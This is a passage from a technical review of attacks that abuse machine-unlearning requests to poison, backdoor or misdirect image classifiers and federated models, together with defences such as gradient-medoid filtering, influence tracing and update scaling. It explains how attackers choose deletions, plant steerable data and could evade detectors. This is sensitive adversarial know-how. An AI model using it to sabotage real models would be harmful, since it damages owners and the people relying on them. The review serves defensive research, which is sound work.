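| Softmax | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.287 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.313 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.242 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.206 |

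The attack at least doubled the error for every method except temperature scaling, whose error rose by three-quarters. Isotonic regression had the lowest error after the attack. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the error from about 0.2 to between 0.28 and 0.43.

Qian and colleagues also prove that, for a simple logistic model with $d$ features and $n$ training examples, overconfidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$ when that ratio is small. Randomly deleting 5 per cent of the data would raise the ratio by only about 5 per cent. This fits the small effect of random deletion in the table, although the theorem does not cover neural networks.

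Two existing defences, adversarial training and a related method for poisoned data, did not stop the attack. The requests also worked on architectures and unlearning methods that the attacker had not used to design them.

Qian and colleagues found that their attack increased uncertainty errors much more than Zhao and colleagues' attack did, but they compared the two only on inputs whose labels had not changed. Zhao and colleagues' attack is meant to change labels, so the comparison leaves out the inputs on which it succeeded. It shows that attacks on labels are a poor way to manipulate confidence, but it doesn't show that they do less harm overall.

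### Deletions that make evasion easier

Deletions can also make a model easier to attack at test time. In *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Zhao and colleagues study models trained to resist such attacks. Even randomly deleting 2 to 10 per cent of the training data with the first-order update reduced this resistance on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Ordinarily trained models were less affected, probably because robust training relies more heavily on the data.

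The attacker can do better by deleting training examples close to the intended victim in the network's internal representation. The victim then lies in a sparse region, where the model has few examples from which to learn a reliable boundary. Zhao and colleagues measure sparseness using both relative and absolute distances. Relative distances alone would not distinguish an input whose neighbours are all 1 unit away from one whose neighbours are all 10 units away.

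Some neighbours matter more than others, so the attacker prefers deletions that weaken the model in the direction the later alteration will push the input. Unlike the static attack, this one works only if the attacker can alter the input at test time.

### Choosing the target after training

Zhou and colleagues use planted data instead of genuine data, and let the attacker decide which error to cause after planting the data. The attacker contributes several groups of examples, each pulling the model's parameters in a different direction. Deleting a group removes its pull, so the attacker can steer the model by choosing how much of each group to delete.

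With two parameters, three groups are enough to move the model in any direction. If their pulls are equally strong and point 120 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, deleting equal amounts of the second and third groups moves the model in the direction of the first. Deleting other combinations moves it in other directions. Zhou and colleagues extend this arrangement to more dimensions, using a regular simplex instead of a triangle. They place the groups where the loss is close to convex so that the effects of deletions are more predictable.

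An attacker needs $n + 1$ groups to move a model freely in $n$ dimensions. A deep network can have millions of parameters, but 5 per cent of CIFAR-100 is only 2,500 images. The attacker can therefore steer the model in only a small fraction of the possible directions, and the claim that the attack can reach arbitrary targets is based on experiments.

When the attacker had a single target and deleted 5 per cent of CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time against the first-order update, compared with 80.0 per cent for Zhao and colleagues' attack. Against the other three approximate methods, the two attacks' success rates differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The attacker also has to know the model's parameters at the time of the deletion.

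Zhou and colleagues' attack had a much larger advantage over competing attacks when there were up to 20 possible targets. They required the competing attacks to divide their data among all the targets in advance, and their success rates fell sharply. This requirement is reasonable for attacks that poison the training data for a particular target, but not for Zhao and colleagues' static attack, which plants no data and can choose its target when it chooses the deletions. The real advantage of Zhou and colleagues' attack over the static attack is that it can use one set of planted data for several attacks in succession.

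Three backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did not detect either attack on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. This is unsurprising for the static attack, which has no trigger to detect.

### Why record checks fail and what a limit would cost

Genuine data would pass every record check tested in *Unlearn and Burn* because they exactly match the stored training set. Confirming that the requester contributed the data does not help either, because the attacker did contribute them. A single request looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from an honest person who wants that example erased. The only evidence of an attack is the combination of examples and how deleting them affects the model.

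An owner could instead limit how many examples each person may delete. For a strongly convex model, Theorem 1 shows that this also limits how far one person can move the parameters. With a limit of 50, an attacker who needed to delete 2,500 images would have to spread them across 50 accounts. This would stop someone with a single account, but might not stop an organisation or an attacker who created many accounts before training.

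This protection would also limit what honest people can delete. Someone who had contributed 400 photographs could delete only 50, and the model would keep the influence of the other 350. The law allows exceptions to the right to erasure, but having contributed a lot of data is not one of them. Zhao and colleagues go further and describe the right as unconditional.

A limit of 50 deletions per month would make the honest contributor take eight months to remove everything, and it would only delay the attacker. If the owner uses exact unlearning, the final model has the same distribution whether the deletions arrive together or over several years, as long as the attacker chose them in advance and the rest of the data stay the same.

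The owner could also accept only requests to delete everything a person has contributed. An attacker with 20 examples in one account could then delete all of them or none, instead of choosing from about a million possible subsets. But someone who wanted to remove one embarrassing photograph would have to withdraw all the others, and the model would lose useful data. The rule would make no difference where each person contributes a single record, as in a survey, because an attacker would already have to recruit the people whose records he wanted deleted or take over their accounts.

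## Defences based on gradient influence

An owner who can't recognise a malicious request in advance can carry it out and then look for the damage. Qian and colleagues propose such a defence against their own attack, which uses modification requests. The defence compares the gradients of the training examples and removes examples that look unlike the rest of their class.

### How the defence finds suspicious examples

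The owner first carries out every request as usual, which produces the updated parameters $\theta_u$ and a training set in which the altered images have replaced the originals. The owner then computes the loss gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta_u)$ for every example $z$ in that set, including the unaltered ones.

Next, the owner searches each class for medoids. The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. A large class can have several medoids, each representing the examples around it. For a class with examples $\tilde D_c$, the owner looks for the set $Q$ of $\nu_c$ medoids that solves

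$$\min_{Q \subset \tilde D_c,\; |Q| = \nu_c}\; \sum_{z \in \tilde D_c} \min_{q \in Q} \|\nabla\ell(z;\theta_u) - \nabla\ell(q;\theta_u)\|_2.$$

Each example that is not a medoid joins its nearest medoid. The owner treats isolated medoids as suspicious and unlearns them with an existing method. Qian and colleagues do not define "isolated". Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) use the same kind of search against ordinary data poisoning in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, and they call a medoid isolated if no other example joins it.

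Suppose a class has four examples with one-dimensional gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and the owner wants two medoids. The best choice is 1.1 and 5.0, which gives a total distance of 0.2. The examples at 1.0 and 1.2 are grouped with 1.1, but 5.0 is alone in its group, so the owner removes it. If the attacker has a second malicious example at 5.1, the best medoids are 1.1 and either 5.0 or 5.1. The two malicious examples then form their own group, so the owner removes neither.

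An honest example can also be an outlier. If the example at 5.0 were a genuine photograph of a rare dog breed, the owner would still remove it, even though the person who contributed it may not have requested its deletion.

The number of medoids determines how many honest examples the owner loses. With three medoids for the original four gradients, the best medoids are 5.0 and two of the others. The remaining example joins one of those two, so an honest example ends up alone in its cluster, as does the malicious one. With a single medoid, every other example joins it and the owner finds nothing. Qian and colleagues set the number of medoids at 20 or 40 per cent of the examples, so in principle the owner could remove almost that share of the training data.

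The defence never refuses a request, which avoids the legal difficulty of turning away honest people. If it flags an honestly modified example, the owner removes the whole example instead of only the part the requester wanted removed.

### How the search is made affordable

Finding the best medoids exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large dataset. Qian and colleagues therefore build the set one medoid at a time, always adding the example that reduces the total distance most. They then repeatedly swap a medoid for another example, choosing the swap that reduces the total distance most, until no swap reduces it further.

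In the small class, choosing either 1.1 or 1.2 as the first medoid gives a total distance of 4.1. If the search picks 1.2 and then adds 5.0, the total falls to 0.3. Exchanging 1.2 for 1.1 lowers it to 0.2, and no further exchange improves it.

Even this takes a lot of computation. A class with 900 examples and 180 medoids has 129,600 possible exchanges, and comparing each with all 900 examples would take about 117 million distance calculations per round. Qian and colleagues reduce the work with a method for multi-armed bandits, the standard problem of finding the best of several options from random trials. The owner estimates the value of each exchange from a random sample of examples, discards the exchanges that are clearly worse, and does more calculations for those with similar values. This gives the same result as the full search with high probability.

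Yang and colleagues save computation differently, by using the gradient with respect to the input of the network's last layer instead of the gradient with respect to all its parameters. For a ResNet-18, this replaces about 11 million numbers per example with 512.

### Why malicious examples might stand out

Many ordinary poisons, like those in Di and colleagues' camouflaged attack, produce gradients similar to that of the target image with the attacker's label. Yang and colleagues argue that this pulls the gradients of the effective poisons away from those of their own class. The poisons also differ from one another, because each starts from a different image and approaches the target's gradient along a different path.

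Their evidence comes from gradient matching, a poisoning attack of this kind. Of 500 poisons used against a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only 8 per cent were needed for the attack to succeed. Most of these became isolated medoids within the first 20 passes through the data. They did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so simpler filters based on those measures removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

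The argument is weaker for modification requests. Qian and colleagues assume that the average gradient of the altered examples must match the gradient of the target $x_s$ with the attacker's label $y_s$, both measured on the updated model. But if the attack has succeeded and the model confidently gives the target that label, the target's gradient is close to zero. Altered examples that matched it would look like the many examples the model has learned well.

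The first-order update also doesn't require any single altered example to be unusual. Let $g_s$ be the target's gradient with the attacker's label, and let $g_p$ and $\tilde g_p$ be the gradients of a training example before and after its alteration, all measured on the original model. For a small unlearning rate $\tau$, the update changes the target's loss by approximately

$$-\tau\, g_s^\top \sum_{p=1}^{P} (\tilde g_p - g_p).$$

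Only the sum of the alterations' contributions to the product with $g_s$ matters, so 3,000 alterations that contribute 0.01 each have the same effect as 6 that contribute 5 each, since both total 30. Although the 6 might well stand out in their classes, the 3,000 would not necessarily do so. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the defence works against requests this large.

### How well the defence worked

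Qian and colleagues tested the defence against their attack with SISA and two approximate methods. For SISA, they divided 20,000 CIFAR-10 images into five shards and attacked three of them. For the first-order update and unrolling SGD, they used the small Dogfish dataset and a two-layer network.

| Unlearning method | Data altered | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
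|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 4% | 52.5% | 0% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| SISA | 6% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| SISA | 8% | 87.5% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| SISA | 10% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| First-order | 4% | 65.0% | 0% | 88.6% | 82.7% |
| First-order | 6% | 77.5% | 0% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| First-order | 8% | 97.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| First-order | 10% | 100% | 0% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
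| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 62.5% | 0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Unrolling SGD | 6% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 82.7% |
| Unrolling SGD | 8% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| Unrolling SGD | 10% | 100% | 0% | 74.9% | 82.6% |

The attack succeeded between 52.5 and 100 per cent of the time without the defence and at most 5 per cent of the time with it. The standard errors imply 40 trials per setting, so 5 per cent is two successes. Even if all 40 trials failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 7 per cent.

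Qian and colleagues also state that the defence retains accuracy and even improves it slightly, but their results do not support this for the smaller attacks on Dogfish. With the first-order update and 4 per cent of the data altered, the defence lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 82.7 per cent. With 8 or 10 per cent altered, the defence raised accuracy, but only because the attack had done more damage.

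These comparisons are with an attacked model. The defence removes isolated examples whether or not there is an attacker, so an owner would also want to know its effect when all the requests are honest. Qian and colleagues do not report this effect, or how many of the removed examples were honest.

Yang and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy more directly. Against an undefended ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 95.0 per cent, gradient matching succeeded 45 per cent of the time. When the number of medoids equalled 10 per cent of the data, the attack's success rate fell to 2.3 per cent and accuracy to 92.5 per cent. At 30 per cent, the figures were 0.7 and 87.1 per cent. The defence was less effective against a backdoor attack, whose success rate fell from 78.5 to 11.6 per cent.

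With SISA, the defence raised accuracy by about 10 points in every setting. But to get the improved model, the owner must train each attacked shard again for the full 200 epochs. SISA has already retrained those shards once to carry out the deletion requests, so the defence roughly doubles the computation. Qian and colleagues criticise other robust training methods for requiring retraining, but their own defence also requires it with SISA.

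They also tested the defence with the first-order update on 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The attack's success rate was between 53.9 and 62.5 per cent without the defence and at most 5 per cent with it. This is better evidence than the Dogfish results that the defence works on a deep network, but they give no accuracy figures for this test. When 6 or 8 per cent of the data were altered, the standard errors imply 32 trials without the defence and 40 with it, so the two rates do not seem to come from the same set of attacks.

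All these results would be easier to interpret if the tests had included a control that removed a random fifth of the data and updated the model again, since that might also disrupt a carefully tuned attack. Without that comparison, the tests show that the whole procedure stopped the attack, but not that it did so by finding the malicious examples.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Qian and colleagues write that with the defence in place, an owner need not worry about attackers who choose their requests cleverly. They do not prove this, and they tested only requests designed without the defence in mind.

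Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their experiments used existing attacks unchanged. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade the search by making effective poisons form groups, like the pair at 5.0 and 5.1. They expect this to be difficult because the poisons' gradients would have to stay similar throughout training. They leave it to future work to determine whether a better choice of starting images would help.

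Grouping may be easier with modification requests, which need to pass only one inspection. The attacker already simulates the owner's update at every step of the search for good alterations. To evade the defence, the attacker could add a loss term that penalises the distance between the gradients of paired examples on the updated model.

An attacker who contributes data before training could also plant near-identical images and alter them in the same way. Exact copies with the same label have identical gradients, so neither copy would stand alone unless both became medoids. The owner could look for duplicates, but many clean datasets contain them too. Using more medoids could separate the pairs, but it would also remove more clean examples.

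### Whether influence estimates are reliable in deep networks

The gradient influence defence compares gradients without multiplying them by the inverse Hessian, so it ignores how easily the parameters move in each direction. Despite its name, it therefore does not estimate how much each example affects the model. Two examples can have very different gradients even if both have little effect on it.

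An influence function takes this into account, but it assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to small changes. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assumption does not strictly hold in deep networks. The estimates can also depend on the numerical method used to approximate the inverse Hessian.

Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, tested whether influence estimates can guide a deletion. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and chose 5,000 random images as the forget set. From the forget set's average gradient $g_F$, they estimated the influence vector $v = H^{-1}g_F$. They then altered training images in the direction

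$$\delta_x = \nabla_x \langle \nabla_\theta \ell(x, y; \theta), -v \rangle$$

and trained the model briefly on the altered images. If the method worked, this short training would move the parameters roughly where deletion would.

Before running the main tests, Wu and colleagues found two errors in the existing code for the method. The code calculated the directions on randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled images but applied them to the original images. Its changes to the labels were also so small that the computer rounded them away. Wu and colleagues corrected the first error and tested the image changes without the label changes.

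The corrected method still did not reproduce retraining. A model retrained without the forget set classified 94.6 per cent of it correctly, about the same as its accuracy on new images. The best model from the influence-based method classified all of the forget set correctly. Its average difference from the retrained model, over several measures of accuracy and membership, was 4.4, compared with 1.7 for SalUn, an existing approximate unlearning method. Stronger alterations separated the forget set from the retained data more clearly but reduced accuracy.

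Wu and colleagues repeated the test with three pairs of models and forget sets, without adjusting the settings. The method failed their criterion for successful deletion every time. On average, it brought the model no closer to a retrained model than the same short training on unaltered images did.

This is limited evidence against influence estimates, because the method may have failed either by estimating the parameter change inaccurately or by not finding alterations to the images that could produce that change. The study also covers only random deletion and does not test whether influence estimates can identify malicious examples.

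The direction $\delta_x$ has the same form as the gradient that Qian and colleagues' attacker uses against the second-order update, except that it uses the target's loss instead of the forget set's. Yet their attack succeeds, because the owner actually applies the influence-based update. The attacker only has to predict the result of that update, even if it poorly approximates retraining.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detection more directly in *Δ-Influence*. They used EK-FAC, an approximation that makes influence functions practical to compute for large networks, to search for the poisoned images behind a known error. They altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with gradient matching, also called Witches' Brew. EK-FAC found 17.4 per cent of the poisoned images, and only 0.8 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 1 per cent expected from picking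 images at random.

EK-FAC did much better on a backdoor with a faint pattern spread across the whole image. It found all 500 poisons, but with a precision of 2.9 per cent, which means it flagged about 17,000 images. An owner who removed them all would lose a third of the training data.

### Tracing an error back to its cause

Li and colleagues improve on these results by measuring how influence changes. The owner starts with one input $t$ that the model misclassifies because of the attack. Each training example $z$ gets a score,

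$$I(z, t) = \nabla\ell(t;\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla\ell(z;\theta),$$

which is positive if training on $z$ makes the wrong prediction more likely. The owner then gives the input a random label, blurs or rotates it, changes its colours, and computes the scores again.

These changes break the connection between the input and the poisons, so the poisons' scores fall sharply. The scores of clean examples tend to change less, or in no consistent direction. The owner repeats this with several transformations and flags an example only if its score falls far enough in nearly all of them, such as at least 9 out of 10, because a clean example's score may fall sharply once or twice by chance.

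Retraining without the flagged images reduced the success rates of three kinds of poisoning attack to below 5 per cent on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. EK-FAC alone achieved this in three of the six cases. The owner does not need to know the attack method, but must have noticed at least one error it causes.

Most of the flagged examples were still clean. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found 19.4 per cent of the poisons, and its precision was 3.3 per cent (about 97 poisons among 2,900 flagged images). Retraining without all the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while removing only the other 80.6 per cent of the poisons left the success rate at 100 per cent.

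This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a small share of the poisons causes most of the attack's effect. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the first set also contained about 2,800 clean images and the second contained none. Some of those images may also have contributed to the error.

Using more misclassified inputs improves precision. Li and colleagues used a trigger patch to poison 10 per cent of the images in Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Precision rose from 49.0 per cent with one misclassified input to 67.2 per cent with ten. Accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent when EK-FAC used one input.

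The method is less reliable when it starts from a known poison than from an error. When Li and colleagues started from a poisoned Witches' Brew training image on CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4 per cent of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, the method worked in the same test. An owner who finds one suspicious image in a modification request may therefore be unable to trace the rest until somebody notices an error caused by the attack.

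### Whether unlearning removes the damage

Finding the malicious examples only helps if the owner can undo their effect. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether practical approximate unlearning methods can do this for image classifiers and language models. They used targeted poisoning meant to cause particular errors, indiscriminate poisoning that lowers overall performance, and a new attack that adds Gaussian noise to the training data.

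Poisoning is a useful test of unlearning because researchers know what effect the deleted data had and can check whether it remains. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the unlearning methods they tested failed to remove this effect across different attacks and models, even with a relatively large amount of computation. They conclude that these methods currently offer little benefit over retraining.

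*MUBox* (2025) reports more mixed results. It compares unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, assuming that the owner has identified all the poisons. The methods' performance varied with the type of attack and the amount of poisoned data. One method coped with 2,500 mislabelled images but could not maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000.

Li and colleagues compared five methods for unlearning the examples their detector had flagged. Retraining worked well, and so did continuing to train without the flagged examples, which takes less computation and relies on the network forgetting them. SCRUB and SSD removed the poisoning but reduced accuracy because they also targeted the clean images among those flagged. A fifth method failed to remove the poisoning. The success of continued training is more encouraging than Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, but it was shown for only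 three attacks on image classifiers.

These studies all concern poisons present from the start of training. The damage from a modification request may be easier to undo. In the one-parameter model, suppose the owner trained on 2, 3, 4 and 11, and an attacker then asks to replace 11 with 51. The first-order update with $\tau = 0.1$ raises the parameter from 5 to 9. If the owner flags the 51 and deletes it with the same method, the parameter falls to 4.8, close to its value before the attack.

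Suppose instead that the 51 had been in the data from the start. Training on 2, 3, 4 and 51 gives a parameter of 15, and the same deletion method lowers it only to 11.4, although retraining without the 51 would give 3. The method now has to undo the result of full training, whereas in the first case it mostly reversed a single small update of its own. This may explain how Qian and colleagues' defence can succeed with methods that fail against ordinary poisoning.

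If a single update caused the malicious change, the owner could also undo it exactly by keeping a copy of the previous parameters. After finding the malicious requests, the owner would restore the copy and carry out only the honest requests. The copy is still influenced by data that honest people have asked to erase, so the owner would have to delete it soon after the check.

### When the owner finds only some of the harmful data

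A detector rarely finds every malicious example. Corrective unlearning is the task of removing the harm when the owner has identified only part of the manipulated data. In unlearning for privacy, by contrast, the requester specifies all the data to be removed.

Exact unlearning does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues, in which retraining removed a simple backdoor when all the poisons were left out, but not when only a random half were. Li and colleagues found that the owner had to identify nearly every poison to remove the backdoor with the faint pattern. Witches' Brew seems to be an exception, since identifying a fifth of the poisons was enough.

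When only some of the poisoned examples have been identified, an approximate method can do better than retraining if it removes the association between the trigger and the class, and not only the effect of those examples. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set, and other poisons with the same trigger are likely to depend on many of the same parameters. Schoepf's version of SSD reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

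These methods could help against a camouflaged backdoor after a deletion activates it, because the poisons remain in the training set. They could also help against a modification request, which leaves altered examples in the data. But neither Li and colleagues nor Schoepf designed their methods for malicious unlearning requests, and Qian and colleagues tested theirs only against modification requests.

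These detectors have nothing to remove when an attack deletes genuine data. After Zhao and colleagues' static attack, all the remaining examples are genuine, and the error comes from deleting the others. In the small class, deleting 1.0 and 1.1 would leave 1.2 and 5.0, and searching those two could not reveal what was missing. The owner would have to check the examples named in a deletion request before erasing them, or test what the updated model can still do.

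### Protecting what the model should keep

Some later defences limit the damage a deletion request can do instead of searching for malicious data. Ren and colleagues' scope-aware unlearning trains a language model to keep answering ordinary prompts, and *FedMUA* (2025) scales down unusually large updates in federated learning.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* considers an attacker who requests that a language model forget one subject in order to damage its knowledge of another. This is possible because models store different pieces of knowledge in overlapping internal features, which is known as superposition. The defence leaves this overlap in place. The model's owner lists the people or other entities that the model must still know about, and uses a separate set of unrelated entities to monitor its general performance.

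The owner must still grant legitimate requests and remove the requested knowledge. This makes the defence relevant to deletion requests that look entirely honest, which record checks and gradient comparisons cannot stop. But the owner has to guess which knowledge an attacker might want to damage, and only the general monitoring would protect a target missing from the list.

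## Whether distributing the training weakens the attacks

The attacks in the previous sections mostly target an owner who holds all the training data. In federated learning, the data stay with separate clients, such as hospitals or phones. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it further on its own data, and the server combines the results into a new model. An attacker who controls one client influences only part of each round, so distributing the training might make malicious deletions less harmful.

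The standard way to combine the clients' models is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and returns the parameters $w_k$, the new model is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

If ten clients hold equal amounts of data, each gets a weight of one tenth.

### How a server removes a client's data

Federated unlearning is harder than ordinary unlearning because the server never held the data. A deleted example has also influenced every client, since each round starts from a model that earlier rounds shaped. Exact unlearning requires training again from the start without the example, with all the clients taking part again.

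Several methods try to avoid full retraining. In FedEraser, clients periodically store their updates, then adjust them after a deletion to imitate training without the deleted data. FedRecover estimates the updates that the remaining clients would have sent and asks for real ones only in some rounds. In FedU, the client that requests a deletion uses influence functions to estimate the deletion's effect, then subtracts that estimate from its own update. SIFU provides certified removal by returning to an earlier state of the model, adding noise and training for a few more rounds. KNOT still relies on retraining but groups clients into clusters.

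### Why an attack might weaken

Averaging dilutes what a single client sends. If one of ten equally weighted clients is malicious and adds a shift $v$ to its parameters, the shared model moves by only $v/10$. The attacker could send $10v$ to compensate, but if $v$ is about as long as an honest update, the malicious update would be about ten times as long as the others and easy to notice.

The attacker also can't see the other clients' data. White-box attacks on centrally trained models use gradients and Hessians computed on the whole training set, but a malicious client can compute them only on its own data. If it has only images of cats and dogs, it can learn little from them about how the model separates ships from airplanes.

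Finally, honest clients keep correcting the model, which gradually undoes a single disturbance but can't remove an influence that returns in every round. Suppose a model has one parameter, the best value for every honest client is 3, and each client moves the parameter halfway to its own best value in every round. If an attacker shifts the shared parameter to 4 once and then behaves honestly, the parameter falls to 3.5 after one round and 3.25 after two. But if one of ten clients trains in every round on data whose best value is 13, the parameter settles at 4.

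Training one model on all ten clients' data would also give 4. More generally, if each client sends one gradient per round and the server weights each gradient by how much data the client has, the average equals the gradient on the pooled data. Averaging therefore doesn't weaken poisoned data compared with central training in which the attacker supplies the same data. A fair test of whether distributing the training weakens the attack has to keep the attacker's share of the data constant.

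Dilution can also weaken honest deletion requests. If a server averaged one client's deletion update with nine ordinary updates, the deletion would have only a tenth of its intended effect. A server that corrects for this also restores the full effect of malicious deletions.

Federated learning helps the attacker in some respects. Every client receives the current model, so a malicious client has the parameters that an outsider would have to approximate with a substitute model. The server also can't inspect the clients' data, so it can't look for altered images or compare a deletion request with stored records.

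### Splitting the data within one organisation

SISA offers a simpler test of distribution, because a single owner splits the data and the models trained on the shards vote instead of being averaged. When Qian and colleagues tested their defence on SISA, they attacked only three of the five shards, just enough for a majority. Without the defence, their modification requests still succeeded 75 per cent of the time with 6 per cent of the data altered.

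An attacker who reaches more shards can fail in some of them and still succeed overall. If the attack worked in each shard independently with probability 0.9, it would succeed in all three of three attacked shards 73 per cent of the time, but in at least three of five 99 per cent of the time. In tests with 4 per cent of the data altered, the success rate rose from 52.5 per cent with three attacked shards to 72 per cent with five. With 8 per cent altered, it rose from 87.5 to 100 per cent. Random alterations had little effect, so the errors didn't come merely from noise in the data.

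Attacking all five shards is also more realistic than attacking only three. SISA assigns examples to shards at random, so thousands of altered images would normally end up spread across all five. The attacker would have to know or guess the assignment to concentrate them in three.

The success rate of 75 per cent can't be compared directly with the 76 per cent that Qian and colleagues achieved against the first-order update on an unsplit model, even though the same share of data was altered. The unsplit model was a ResNet-18 trained on all 50,000 images for 20 epochs, while each shard's model was a six-layer network trained on 4,000 images for 200 epochs. The unlearning method differed too. The tests with three and five shards are comparable with each other, but they don't show what happens without splitting.

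The same problem affects the results of Zhao and colleagues. Their chosen deletions may succeed less often against SISA because SISA retrains rather than because it splits the data.

Huang, Mao and Zhong tested their camouflaged backdoor on CIFAR-10 by retraining both an unsplit model and a five-shard one. Splitting nearly doubled the data the attacker needed but did not stop the attack.

### Deletion requests with altered data

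*FedMUA* studies a malicious client that wants the shared model to misclassify an example belonging to another client. For instance, if several banks train a credit-rating model together, one might use deletion requests to make the model give a competitor's customer a low rating.

According to the paper, simply unlearning the training examples that matter most to the target is ineffective in federated learning. None of its experiments tests this by deleting those examples unaltered. The nearest evidence comes from adapting two attacks designed for centralised training, Zhao and colleagues' chosen deletions and Di and colleagues' camouflaged poisons. Both had success rates near zero on MNIST and only about 20 per cent on CIFAR-10.

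These low rates may not be due to averaging. The main comparison used requests covering 0.1 to 1 per cent of the data, while Zhao and colleagues deleted 1 to 5 per cent in their central tests on CIFAR-10. Raising the share to 10 per cent helped the adapted attacks only slightly. But the federated version of Zhao and colleagues' attack also had to choose its deletions using only the malicious client's data, and not having the other clients' data may have weakened it as much as averaging did.

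In the redesigned attack, the attacker first uses influence functions to find which of its own examples most help the model classify the target correctly. It then selects a group of these that all have the same label, so that their effects don't cancel out.

Next, the attacker moves the features of each selected example towards those of the target. The malicious client retrains its own model on the altered examples and sends the result to the server as an unlearning update. *FedMUA* assumes that the altered examples have a different label from the target, so the model learns to assign the wrong class to inputs near the target. However, the selection rule doesn't guarantee that the labels differ, and examples that help the model classify the target correctly will often share the target's label.

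*FedMUA* allows changes as large as the distance between the training example and the target, so an altered example can be identical to the target. In that case, the attack amounts to training on mislabelled copies of the target. Qian and colleagues' central attacker, by contrast, could change each colour value by only 8 out of 255.

This may explain why the attack did much worse when the attacker picked the examples at random and altered them in the same way. If the alterations turn every example into a near copy of the target, the original features hardly matter, but the labels do. Random examples have mixed labels, some of them correct, so their effects would partly cancel out.

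### Results under different ways of combining updates

*FedMUA* tested the attack with FedEraser and KNOT, and with three alternatives to averaging that are meant to limit the effect of malicious clients. The median rule takes the median of each parameter across the clients. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. Krum selects the client model closest to most of the others.

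For example, suppose nine clients send the value 1 for some parameter and an attacker sends 11. The average is 2, while the median, the trimmed mean and any honest client's value are 1. These rules work well against extreme values, but they can't exclude a malicious value that lies within the range of honest ones.

The next table gives attack success rates from *FedMUA*, averaged here across three datasets (shopping records, MNIST and CIFAR-10) and both unlearning methods. Two clients were malicious, and any wrong label counted as a success.

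| Rule | Clients have similar data | Clients have different data |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Median | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 89.2% | 67.5% |
| Krum | 88.3% | 65.0% |

The choice of rule made a difference of at most 5 percentage points. Differences between the clients' data mattered more, especially on MNIST, where the average success rate fell from 84 to 49 per cent. Unlearning without the attack caused errors on at most 15 per cent of targets.

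The result for Krum is surprising because Krum uses only one client's model in each round. If it always selected an honest client, the malicious data would have no effect. The high success rate therefore suggests that Krum sometimes selected a malicious client, whose model then became the shared model without being averaged with the others.

*FedMUA* reports, as its main result, 80 per cent success with only 0.3 per cent malicious requests, but that percentage understates what the attacker needs. The paper defines it as a share of a client's own data, which would be 7 or 8 images per malicious client if 20 clients divided CIFAR-10 equally. The attacker also controlled two whole clients, which was 10 per cent of the 20 clients in the FedEraser tests and 20 per cent of the 10 in the KNOT tests.

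Reducing the share of malicious clients weakened the attack. Two malicious clients had a high success rate among 20 clients, but the rate dropped significantly when they made up about 3 per cent of all clients. In another test with 20 clients, a single malicious client succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10 per cent on MNIST. With four malicious clients, the average success rate was about 80 per cent in most cases.

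Limiting the alterations to the examples also weakened the attack. With FedEraser and FedAvg, limiting them to 60 per cent of the maximum reduced the success rate from 95 to 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85 to 65 per cent on MNIST. A server would struggle to enforce such a limit because it never sees the altered examples.

### Shrinking unusually large updates

*FedMUA* also proposes a defence, based on the observation that malicious clients send larger updates than honest ones in the first rounds. The server measures the length of each update and multiplies unusually long ones by a constant $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 20 equally weighted clients, this cuts each scaled update's weight from 1/20 to 1/200.

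At this setting, the attack still succeeded 35 per cent of the time on the shopping records, 15 per cent on MNIST and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, average success rates were between 84 and 93 per cent. The attack may still succeed partly because malicious updates stand out mainly in the early rounds, so the server may miss later ones.

Two existing defences did worse. With federated adversarial training, in which clients also train on deliberately altered examples, attacks still succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average, even when 90 per cent of the examples were altered. An anomaly detector reduced the success rate by only 20 per cent on average.

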